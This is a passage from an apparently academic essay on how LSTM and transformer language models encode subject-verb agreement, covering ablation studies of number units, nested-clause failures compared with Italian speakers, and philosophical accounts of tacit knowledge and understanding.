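With unit 776 removed, the network still gets 48% of sentences with subjects like "the boys near the car" right. If only the short-range units chose the verb, it should get nearly all of them wrong. The remaining units must therefore also contribute some trace of the subject's number, or a fixed preference strong enough to decide the form of some verbs.

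### Right units, wrong verb

Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units are "almost always making the right prediction", even when the network chooses the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units may be responsible for the error. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Giulianelli and colleagues, whose probes of the same network suggested that number information was poor or missing in failed sentences.

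Taken literally, these claims conflict. If unit 988 correctly encodes "singular", then the state that includes unit 988 contains the subject's number, even if a probe fails to detect it. But a probe's output is a weighted sum over many units. Suppose that the long-range units together raise the score of "greets" relative to "greet" by 2.1 points, while ten short-range units each lower it by 0.25. "Greet" then wins by 0.4 points, so the network makes an error although its long-range units encode the correct number. A probe that weights the units in a similar way will also output "plural". Its failure would then show that the competing signals outweigh the correct one, which is still present.

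This explanation probably does not cover all the failures. In the training sentences for the probes trained just after an attractor, the last noun always had the wrong number, so these probes cannot have learned to follow it. They still did badly on failed sentences, so the protected signal was probably wrong in some of those sentences. The probes were also weak at the subject, which suggests that the network sometimes fails to store the number properly when it reads the subject.

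The choice of sentences may explain the rest. The templates contain common nouns in simple phrases, so the number units nearly always receive a clear signal. The probing study used Wikipedia sentences, which have rarer nouns and more complicated structures. Both kinds of failure could occur in the same network: it may not store the number of some subjects properly, and it may store the number of others correctly but have it outweighed by other signals. The intervention at the subject is consistent with this, since it repaired only a minority of the errors.

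The probing result is the stronger of the two observations because it has figures, and the gap between successful and failed sentences appears in every part of the upper layer that the probes read. But each test set had only 50 to 100 sentences, so an accuracy slightly below 50% at one position could be chance. Lakretz and colleagues give no figures for their remark about the long-range units. They call it qualitative and leave the matter to future work. The high decoding scores for units 776 and 988 do not settle the matter, because the network got most of the sentences used to calculate those scores right.

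This would be easy to check by recording the activity of units 776 and 988 in sentences where the intact network failed, then silencing the short-range units to see whether the network then predicts the correct verb. These sentences include the Wikipedia failures and, from the templates with one prepositional phrase, about 77 of the 600 sentences like "the boy near the cars" and 48 of the 600 like "the boys near the car".

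A study of Basque, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), gives some independent support for the idea that a network can have the correct information even when its answer is wrong. An LSTM learned to predict word suffixes, and classifiers could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one. But the classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

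### Tacit knowledge

If the remark is right, whether the network knows the rule of agreement despite its errors depends on what it takes to know a rule without being able to state it. Chomsky proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked how anyone could tell which one guides a speaker.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up an account of tacit knowledge that Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed. Rules that fit the same behaviour can require different causal structures. In Davies's version, a system tacitly knows a rule if one mechanism inside it "operates as a causal common factor" in all the input-to-output transitions that the rule covers. This requires more than outputs that match the rule, but the system doesn't have to look up a stored statement of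 the rule, as it would with explicit knowledge. An intervention can distinguish a common factor from a lookup table, because changing the factor changes all the outputs that depend on it, whereas changing one table entry changes only one output.

Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs represent something, and that the inputs a rule covers share a property that engages the common factor. He argued that neural networks fail the second requirement because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two are not guaranteed to engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that similar inputs need only have similar representations, provided that the network processes them in the same way.

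Budding's main evidence comes from research on how models store facts. Meng and colleagues edited a transformer's weights so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if they had changed a common factor. Budding treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

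The number units are a simpler case. The plural unit stores a negative value after plural subjects, whichever noun is the subject, which comes close to meeting even Davies's stricter condition. Removing the unit harms performance on plural sentences across many nouns and verbs but has little effect on singular ones, as it should if the unit is a common factor for "plural subject, plural verb". The singular unit plays the same role for singular subjects.

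The general rule that a verb agrees with its subject covers both singular and plural, but the network divides it between two units. Unit 1150 is a better candidate for a common factor because it controls the gates of both units, though the evidence for its causal role is weaker.

The short-range units raise a more serious difficulty. The agreement rule applies to both "the boys greet" and "the boys near the car greet", but removing unit 776 has little effect on accuracy in the short sentence. No speaker of English has separate rules for nearby and distant subjects, so it would be odd to conclude that the network knows a rule for distant subjects but, for nearby ones, follows the last noun and only conforms to the agreement rule.

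This conclusion may be premature, because a cause can contribute to a result without being necessary for it. The plural unit, 776, presumably stores the number in "the boys greet" too, and adds to the score of "greet". Accuracy depends only on which verb has the higher score, so it can stay at 100% while the margin shrinks. If removing unit 776 reduced the margin by a similar amount in short and long sentences, the unit would be a common factor in both, and the short-range units would be a second, redundant cause. The accuracies that Lakretz and colleagues report cannot show whether the margin shrinks in this way.

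Even then, the second cause follows a different rule and sometimes determines the verb's number. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to credit the network with tacit knowledge of agreement across an intervening phrase, but not to say that this knowledge alone determines the number of its verbs. Some philosophers would not call such a state knowledge, since it involves no concepts and hardly resembles a belief. Budding sets that question aside and uses "tacit knowledge" to refer to the causal structure.

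### Grammatical gender in French

Lakretz and colleagues note that their key findings held when they retrained the model from different random starting points and with different settings, which suggests that these units did not arise by accident in a single network. Later work also found a similar plural unit in an Italian network.

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) looked for units that carry gender. A French adjective must match its noun in gender, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where "bleue" is feminine like "robe", despite the masculine "sac" in between. Speakers mostly have to learn each noun's gender individually, because its meaning seldom indicates it. The researchers trained eight LSTMs of the same size as the English network on French Wikipedia and ablated their units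 one at a time.

Each network had between one and five units whose loss seriously disrupted gender agreement, by more than 40% in some constructions. The same units were used for both adjectives and past participles. In the network described most fully, unit 1098 carried gender in general, unit 870 carried it for plural nouns, and unit 958 tracked sentence structure. Trained networks therefore commonly seem to store agreement information in a few units, although the units' numbers and exact roles differ between networks. A separate syntax unit is less common. The paper's overview lists one for at most two of the eight networks, so many units may share control of the gates in the others.

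Ablation damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues link this to default reasoning, in which the weights encode the masculine as the default and the feminine depends on an explicit signal. If so, the French networks rely on a default more heavily than the English network, which has a separate unit for singular subjects.

### Agreement circuits in transformers

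In a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to the current position, so the subject's number has to reach the verb through them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced this route in Google's Gemma 2B by using activation patching on pairs of sentences that had a relative clause after the subject and differed only in the subject's number.

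One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Neurons in later steps respond to this direction. The most influential neuron raises the scores of words such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and of words such as "is" and "has" when it is negative. Its use of one signed value for singular and plural is more like the invented LSTM unit than the trained LSTM's pair of units.

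The same head also carried number to the verb in Spanish. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones, the model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. The researchers found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, though in Gemma 2 2B the intervention fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

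A change that affects verbs in two languages in the same way is strong evidence of a common factor. It is better evidence than an ablation because it shifts the output in a predicted way. However, it concerns only the last part of the process: the direction carries the number of the noun that the model has treated as the subject, but does not explain how the model identified that noun. The study also covers only one family of models and two related languages.

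Agreement that doesn't involve verbs may rely on some of the same units as subject-verb agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, examined 67 English phenomena in seven transformers. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these books"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to shared 15% to 23% of these units on average, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%.

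The function of the units is also uncertain. The researchers recorded activity at the last token of complete sentences, after any error had occurred, so some of the units may respond to the mismatch instead of carrying number to the verb. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the loss ranged from 0.8 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

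### A mechanism that changes while the behaviour stays the same

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the mechanism through training. They studied Pythia-1b and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, whose developers saved copies of the models at many stages. Their main sentences were like "The key to the cabinet". They define $G$ as the average log probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and use it to measure how much a set of components matters:

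$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the value after replacing the components' activity with its average. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the value after replacing it with the activity from the partner sentence, which has "keys" in place of "key", and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the model's value on the partner sentence itself. If a set has a sufficiency of 100%, swapping its activity changes the verb as much as changing the subject does.

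Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of training. Its accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, but the components responsible changed considerably:

| Training step | Neurons at the subject needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency | Most important attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
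| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

Most of the smaller models also came to need fewer neurons. The two clearest exceptions were runs already known to have had trouble in training, and in both, the number needed rose again when the trouble occurred.

An agreement test given at step 2,000 and again at the end of training would not have revealed this reorganisation. Davies requires a factor to be common to the transitions but does not require it to be small, which limits how much the reorganisation matters to tacit knowledge. Several hundred neurons could qualify if together they respond to every plural subject, but a single neuron that responds to only some of them would not. In both Pythia and the LSTM, a common factor is easier to find when there are few units.

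Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head from the final model, partly by hand. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. With $G = 3.48$, $G_{\text{avg}} = 0.76$, $G_{\text{swap}} = -2.29$ and $G_{\text{other}} = -3.48$, the circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The ten subject neurons detect plurals. They respond strongly to plural subjects, but no more to singular subjects than to non-nouns, so here "singular" does appear to be the absence of a plural signal. Some of the eight later neurons work against the correct verb, much as the LSTM's short-range units do after an attractor.

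The circuit also accounted for most of the preference in sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 67% to 86% and a sufficiency of 78% to 89%. It therefore covers both long sentences and short ones, where the LSTM's number units are hardest to assess. But it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", while the LSTM's units 776 and 988 still mattered in such sentences. Yao and colleagues do not claim that their circuit is the model's whole mechanism for agreement, and a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. If the model relies on these other components after an adverb, its agreement has more than one cause too.

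## Nested clauses: a failure predicted from the mechanism

If only a few units can carry number past an intervening noun, they should fail when a sentence has two subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues derived this prediction from the mechanism in the English network, then tested it on Italian networks and Italian speakers in *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The study was published in *Cognition* in 2021 as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*.

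### Two numbers to carry at once

In "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", "boys" needs the plural "know" and "farmer" needs the singular "watches". The relative clause sits between the main subject and its verb, so the network has to store the number of "farmer" while it is still storing the number of "boys". If the units work as they do in simpler sentences, they should hold the following:

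| Word just read | Long-range units | Short-range units | Number the next verb needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural, from "boys" | plural, from "boys" | plural |
| farmer | plural, from "boys" | singular, from "farmer" | singular |
| fathers | plural, from "boys" | plural, from "fathers" | singular |
| watches | plural, from "boys" | singular, from "watches" | plural |

After "fathers", both groups of units favour the plural, so the network should wrongly prefer "watch". After "watches", the long-range units still hold the plural from "boys", so the network should get "know" right. The network should therefore make more errors on the inner verb than on the main verb, although the inner verb is much closer to its subject. If errors simply increased with distance, the main verb would have more errors.

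The English network has separate long-range units for singular and plural, but they don't let it keep track of two subjects at once. If both units were active, they would record that one subject was singular and the other plural, but not which verb went with which subject.

The prediction applies only when both dependencies are open at once and the inner one is long. In "The boys say that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters", the outer dependency closes at "say", so the long-range units no longer track "boys" when they reach "farmer". In "The boys that the farmer watches know the daughters", both dependencies are open, but the inner one is short. Just before "watches", the short-range units still hold the singular from "farmer", while the long-range units favour the plural. Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction for the inner verb in such sentences.

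### Twenty Italian networks

They chose Gulordava and colleagues' published Italian network because it handled nested sentences better than the English one. Italian also avoids a complication of English, in which a verb's plural form is usually also its infinitive.

Since the prediction depends on the mechanism, they first checked that the Italian network had the same one. They used simple sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, and ablated each unit in turn. Unit 815 mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell from 94% to 75% when a singular noun followed a plural subject, and from 98% to 95% when a plural noun followed a singular subject. The unit's cell value was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and it kept that sign past the second noun. The invented unit in the headline example worked the same way, but with the signs reversed.

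Lakretz and colleagues then trained 19 more networks on the same text with different random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored the subject's number, shut its input gate and kept its forget gate open until the verb. Seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural, and the other 12 had a unit for only one of the two.

The mechanism is slightly more spread out in Italian than in English, where removing a single unit could reduce accuracy to chance. No single removal did so in the Italian networks, so the researchers removed up to ten of the most important units, one after another. With a plural subject and a singular second noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, and every network was at chance after at most three. Removing more units lowered the average to about 10%, so the networks chose the singular verb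 in about nine sentences out of ten.

Lakretz and colleagues attribute this to a singular default, like the one that contextual decomposition revealed in English. The short-range units could also be responsible, because the last noun in these sentences was singular. But if they were the only cause, the networks should have done equally badly on sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun. All 20 networks did better on those sentences, which supports the default as an explanation.

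The same method found a few units for grammatical gender. After three of these were removed, average accuracy on adjectives was 56% with masculine subjects and 52% with feminine ones. These results showed no sign of a default gender, whereas the French networks seemed to treat the masculine as the default.

### The inner verb

To test both conditions of the prediction, Lakretz and colleagues used four types of sentence. The two clauses were either successive or nested, and the dependency in the inner clause was either short or long. They generated 4,096 Italian sentences of each type, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. The table gives English translations, with the inner verb in bold, and the results for sentences whose two subjects differed in number:

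| Type | Example | Prediction for inner verb | Network's errors on inner verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The boy says that the woman **knows** the dog | Good | Close to 0% |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy **knows** | Good | Close to 0%, but slightly more |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy **observes** avoids | None | Many, but under 50% |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | Poor | Over 50% |

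The network made more errors on the main verb in nested sentences than in successive ones, but it was still clearly better than chance. All three firm predictions about the inner verb were correct, as was the prediction that the network would still handle the main verb.

Guessing would produce an error rate of 50%, so a higher rate means something reliably pushed the verb towards the wrong number. The last noun alone can't be the cause, because the network made almost no errors on the long successive sentences, which contain the same kind of intervening noun. Errors also rose sharply when the two subjects differed in number, which suggests the wrong number came from the main subject.

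The activity of unit 815 supports this explanation. In successive sentences, its activity returned to around zero after the first verb, and the unit then stored the new subject's number and carried it past the next noun. In nested sentences, it kept the main subject's number throughout the relative clause, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number. The second most important unit in this network also carried the main subject's number, though less reliably, and the third showed no clear long-range pattern. None of the three kept the inner subject's number for later use.

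Silencing unit 815 could test this explanation. If the unit pushes the inner verb towards the wrong number, silencing it just before that verb should make the network more accurate there, although silencing it before the main verb would reduce accuracy on the main verb. An improvement at the inner verb would be hard to explain unless the unit was carrying the wrong subject's number.

The usual agreement tests had not revealed this failure, and the network's scores on them gave no reason to expect a below-chance result. Marvin and Linzen tested inner verbs only directly after their subjects, as in "The farmer that the parents love", and long nested sentences are too rare in ordinary text to affect an average score much. Linzen and Leonard had come closest, but they attributed their networks' errors on the inner verb to a rule of thumb about clause length. Lakretz and colleagues examined the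 mechanism and worked out which combination of clauses should cause errors, and on which of the two verbs.

### Italian speakers on the same sentences

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people might also track grammatical number with a small, specialised mechanism. If so, people should make more errors on the inner verb than on the main verb of long nested sentences. They should also make more errors on the inner verb when its dependency is long than when it is short.

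Sixty-one psychology students in Milan, all native speakers of Italian, read 540 sentences each. The words appeared one every half second. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, many with errors of other kinds. The students had to press a key as soon as they noticed an error, and to judge each sentence "correct" or "incorrect" when it ended. The error rates are the proportions of wrong verbs they missed.

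Like the network, people made few errors on successive sentences. In nested sentences, both made more errors when the two subjects differed in number. This effect was larger on the inner verb than on the main verb, so the first prediction held for people too, even though the main verb is always further from its subject.

The second prediction did not hold. People missed more violations when the inner dependency was long, but a mismatch between the subjects did not increase their errors significantly more than it did in short nested sentences. It increased the network's errors much more, because the short-range units no longer helped once a noun was added. People also did better than chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, while the network did worse than chance.

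This last difference is uncertain, partly because the evidence that people were above chance is modest ($p = 0.028$). Chance is also less clearly defined for people than for the network. The network must choose between two verb forms, but people who miss a violation have not chosen the wrong form. Their error rate depends partly on how they answer when unsure. Someone who usually answers "correct" when unsure might miss most violations, while someone who usually answers "incorrect" might catch most of them without knowing which verb was wrong.

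Lakretz and colleagues consider the possibility that the network and people differ only in degree. The network can manage one long dependency at a time but fails on two, while people can manage two and would fail on three. Their example of a difficult but readable sentence with two is about an executive who is worried because an employee hired by the manager has stolen office supplies, with the clauses nested one inside another.

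### Competence and performance

People fail on nested clauses too. Most readers get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Linguists call this structure *centre embedding*, because each clause sits in the middle of another. They generally say that English grammar permits any number of levels, not just one or two, and that people fail because they run out of memory or time. On this view, the failure is one of performance rather than competence.

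*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) defends this explanation because it accounts for slow reactions, errors and the feeling of difficulty. The sentence would just sound wrong if the grammar ruled it out. With a pencil and enough time, readers can also work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. They don't need to learn a new rule to do this, which is a good reason to think they already knew the rule they failed to apply at first.

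A model deserves the same allowance if there is similar evidence. Its rule should work when the supposed limit does not apply, and relaxing the limit should fix the failures without further training on the rule.

The Italian LSTM meets the first of these requirements quite well. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", unit 815 carries the number of "friend" past "boy" to the verb "knows". The network can handle a long dependency in an inner clause as long as the main clause is not using the unit. Its errors on nested clauses therefore look like the result of limited capacity rather than a failure to learn agreement in inner clauses.

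There is no comparable evidence that the limit can be relaxed. The network takes one step per word, so it cannot take longer over a hard sentence. With 1,300 units, it has not run out of memory in the ordinary sense, but it never learned to store the inner subject's number in a free unit and retrieve the two numbers in the right order. Adding units would not help unless training also taught the network to use them this way. Lakretz and colleagues make a related point about recursion, the ability to apply the same procedure to a clause inside a clause. A fully recursive mechanism, limited only by its resources, should work much the same way at each level, but this network uses long-range units for the main clause and has to rely on short-range ones for the clause inside it.

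A lack of training text does not obviously explain the failure either. The network was trained on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, while Lakretz and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear fewer than 30 million words in their first three years. Long nested sentences are rare in both. In other experiments, LSTMs trained on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting failed on deeper ones. As with the counters trained on $a^nb^n$, more examples increased the depth the networks could handle but did not produce a rule that worked at every depth.

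### Instructions and practice

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) reports the same failure in transformers, even though they should be able to avoid it by looking back at "farmer" directly when they predict its verb. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the results for five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. All were nearly perfect on the inner verb of short sentences like "The keys that the man holds are for his car". Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", reduced their accuracy to below chance.

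A below-chance score on the inner verb alone therefore doesn't show that a number unit is overloaded, since transformers have no such cells. For the LSTM, the explanation is also based on the ablations and on unit 815's activity during the sentences.

The title of an earlier version of the transformer study, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), contrasts the models with people. Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair, because people in such experiments receive instructions and the models had received no prompt. In the Italian experiment, the students had 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and after every sentence they learned whether they had answered correctly. The network had to predict a verb from the beginning of a sentence, with no indication that this was a grammar test.

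To make the conditions more equal, Lampinen put example sentences before the test sentence. He used two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lappin reports the following results:

| Examples in the prompt | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | At least as good as people, and better on more complex nesting | Better than people on almost all the nested structures |
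| Eight | Significantly better than with two | Significantly better than with two |

According to Lappin, the prompt with two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received. It also left the models' weights unchanged. If two examples are enough to get the right verbs from a model, it must have learned most of what it needed in training. This kind of evidence justifies an allowance for performance.

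The results do not show that the older transformers would have succeeded if given the same examples. The largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, so Chinchilla's success could be partly due to its size. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that examples help, because it compares each model with itself.

Millière adds that, in Lampinen's analysis of people's early answers, even trained people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the hardest structures. If so, some of the apparent difference between people and models was a difference in experience with the task. But near-chance performance is still better than being consistently wrong, as the LSTM was on long nested sentences.

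The same remedy would probably do little for the LSTM, because it was trained on shuffled sentences, where using one sentence to predict the next has almost no benefit. Even though nobody can give the network the help that people received, we can't attribute its failure to performance without some evidence of an ability that the test failed to bring out. We lack that evidence because we have no way to help the network.

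### More time and deeper nesting

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* objects more broadly to crediting current models with competence, arguing that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change their behaviour on centre embedding or agreement. This is right about a network like the LSTM, but some newer models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more steps and a written record to consult.

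Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, compared DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version or mode of each that uses such reasoning. They wrote 360 sentences with between one and six nested relative clauses and asked the models who did what to whom. Half the sentences described plausible events, and the rest described implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that relies on sentence structure should do equally well on both.

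Without reasoning, accuracy over all questions fell from about 80% with one relative clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences appeared at three clauses and then widened. Claude's results on the easiest questions, such as "What did the dog do?", illustrate both the decline and the effect of reasoning:

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible | Implausible, with reasoning |
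|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 100% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 97.9% | 66.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |

With six clauses, reasoning more than doubled Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences and nearly closed the gap. Extra steps can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour on centre embedding, but they do not always help. On questions that required counting the people or things in a sentence, or following a chain of two relations, reasoning lowered Claude's accuracy on implausible one-clause sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. The other two model families gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

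Meaning may not explain the whole gap. Many of the implausible sentences contain awkward verbs with prepositions, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The boundaries between verbs are harder to see in such a sentence, whether or not the events make sense.

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested people, who scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on plausible sentences with one, two, three and four clauses. They contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steady decline. However, each percentage comes from only 18 answers, given by three people about a single sentence. The rise at four clauses could easily be due to the choice of sentence or readers.

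Hardt (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*. He found that GPT-4 remained highly accurate with three or four levels of centre embedding, unlike people and the other three models he tested, and suggested that it was approaching pure competence. A model that has the rule but not our memory limits should do better than we do on these sentences. According to Lappin, Oh and Linzen similarly attribute the models' advantage to their nearly perfect access to earlier words. But as Madhusudan and colleagues point out, Hardt did not control for plausibility, so some of GPT-4's answers might have come from knowing which events are likely.

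When we test a model's grammatical judgements instead of its answers to questions, we again have to infer its knowledge from probabilities. Wang, in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical centre embeddings by probability, but did not reproduce people's categorical judgements. This failure is weak evidence against competence, because probabilities have no built-in threshold for acceptability. Lappin also reports work by Lau and colleagues in which people's own acceptability ratings were graded.

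Reasoning helps a model work through a sentence much as a pencil helps a reader. Success with reasoning is better evidence of a rule than the LSTM's performance on nested sentences, but it may be evidence of a different kind of knowledge. A model can list the nouns in a deeply nested sentence and pair them with the verbs in reverse order, a method it could have learned from a linguistics textbook. A student who can diagram a sentence in a language they barely speak also has a rule in this sense, but native speakers rely on something else to choose "watches" over "watch" without thinking.

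## What theories of understanding say about these cases

A student who diagrams a sentence and a native speaker who answers without deliberating may both choose "watches". Whether both understand agreement depends partly on facts about them and partly on what "understand" means. Theories of understanding differ on that meaning, so people who accept the same experimental results on LSTMs can still disagree about what the networks understand.

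In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommend specifying both. The system might be a whole class of networks, one trained network, or a trained network with help such as instructions in a prompt. The question "Do LSTMs understand agreement?" has no single answer, because separately trained LSTMs of the same design got very different scores. The dispute over nested clauses in transformers also involved different systems, because Lampinen gave the models example sentences. A model may have an ability with such help that it lacks without it.

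A claim that a model understands should also specify what it understands. There is a good case that the LSTM that classified $a^nb^n$ correctly up to $n=256$ understands strings in that range, but a much weaker case that it understands the language, which has no longest string.

### Abilities and internal models

Chen and colleagues describe two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores distances that someone has measured for a limited number of times. EQUATION calculates

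$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2$$

The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate on the times that LOOK-UP has stored. In the example, LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION gets 76%. If understanding just means doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But if the score is only evidence of understanding, EQUATION may still understand them better, because it represents how distance depends on time.

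On an *ability-based account*, which generalises the behavioural criterion, understanding consists in what a system can do. One of its sources is Wittgenstein, who identified the meaning of a word with its use. On this view, someone who can use "bottle" appropriately in different contexts understands the word, whatever is in their head. The account also doesn't have to treat test scores as a full measure of ability. Researchers care about generalisation, so they can test both systems on a time that LOOK-UP has not stored, such as 1.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 11 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing, so an ability-based account can still rank EQUATION higher.

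This move does not work against Block's machine. LOOK-UP fails because its table has gaps, but a complete table of sentence beginnings up to twenty words has none, so no new input within that length could expose it. If the length limit disqualified the table, it would also disqualify the trained counter, which has a length limit too, from understanding anything about $a^nb^n$. It is more consistent to accept that the table understands agreement in sentences of up to twenty words, although nobody will ever encounter such a table, because it could not fit in the universe.

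On ability-based theories, the trained networks' understanding is a matter of degree. The published English LSTM largely understands agreement across a prepositional phrase, but the Italian one does not understand agreement on the inner verb of a long nested clause, where it does worse than chance.

On a *model-based account*, understanding consists in having suitable representations, algorithms or other internal properties. The best argument for this account is that it separates two cases that are hard to separate on an ability-based account. The complete table and a network with number units could give identical answers, but the table has a separate entry for every sentence beginning, while the network uses the same unit for plural subjects whatever the noun. If we think this difference matters to whether a system has grasped the rule, understanding can't be a matter of answers alone. On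 the model-based account, then, the table doesn't understand agreement, the English network understands it when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, and the Italian network doesn't understand it for the inner verb, because the long-range unit still holds the number of the other subject.

The most serious objection is that an internal state could be correct without the network using it. Chen and colleagues suggest that we would hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if research showed that their brain encoded it. The transformers that miscounted repetitions of "apple" may be a real example, if the probe was detecting the count.

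The obvious reply is to require that the state influence behaviour. Yildirim and Paul's definition of a world model, quoted by Chen and colleagues, requires representations to be "behaviorally efficacious". Chen and colleagues ask whether such a requirement implicitly adds an ability-based commitment. It does, and so does the representational criterion, which requires suitable states to help produce the outputs. Both combine the two accounts. This seems a strength, since each part excludes a case that the other allows. Requiring shared states excludes the table, and requiring influence on behaviour excludes the idle representation.

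The two accounts also depend on each other in practice. To test generalisation, a researcher has to decide which changes to a sentence should affect the answer. For example, replacing "boy" with "boys" should change the verb, but replacing it with "girl" should not. The researcher therefore needs a description of the rule to design the test, and a model-based account requires finding something in the network that fits that description.

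### History and experience

Some philosophers would add further requirements to either account, such as an *etiological* requirement, which concerns a system's history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts a picture in "class 949". We have to look at the training pictures with this label, which showed strawberries, to find out what it is about. Under this requirement, a classifier without the right connection to strawberries would not understand anything about them, however well it sorted images.

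Grammar meets this requirement unusually easily because agreement is a regularity of English sentences, and the LSTM learned it from English sentences. For strawberries, by contrast, the training data contains only pictures. Block's table would fail the requirement if it had arisen by chance. A table made by recording a network's answers is harder to judge, because it is connected to English indirectly, through the network. Chen and colleagues raise a similar question about small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones.

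A *phenomenological* requirement makes experience necessary for understanding. English speakers may feel a jolt at "the keys is" and an LSTM may feel nothing, but there is no accepted way to test whether an LSTM feels anything. Chen and colleagues also report a common objection, drawn from research on people, that a person's sense of understanding something is an unreliable guide to whether they do. The requirement is more plausible for understanding grief than for understanding grammar, since a proofreader too tired to notice a wrong verb still understands agreement.

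### Which tier the number circuit reaches

A model-based account has to specify which internal properties matter. Beckmann and Queloz do this by starting from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects. All their examples are transformers, but the LSTMs have rough counterparts:

| Tier | What the model connects | Example from a transformer | Nearest counterpart in an LSTM |
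|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature that responds to descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge | A unit that stores "plural" after many different nouns |
| State of the world | Things and properties, as facts | A record of the board during a game of Othello | A record of the number of the noun still awaiting its verb |
| Principled | Many facts, by means of a rule that yields them | A circuit that adds numbers on a circle | A cell that counts a's and b's |

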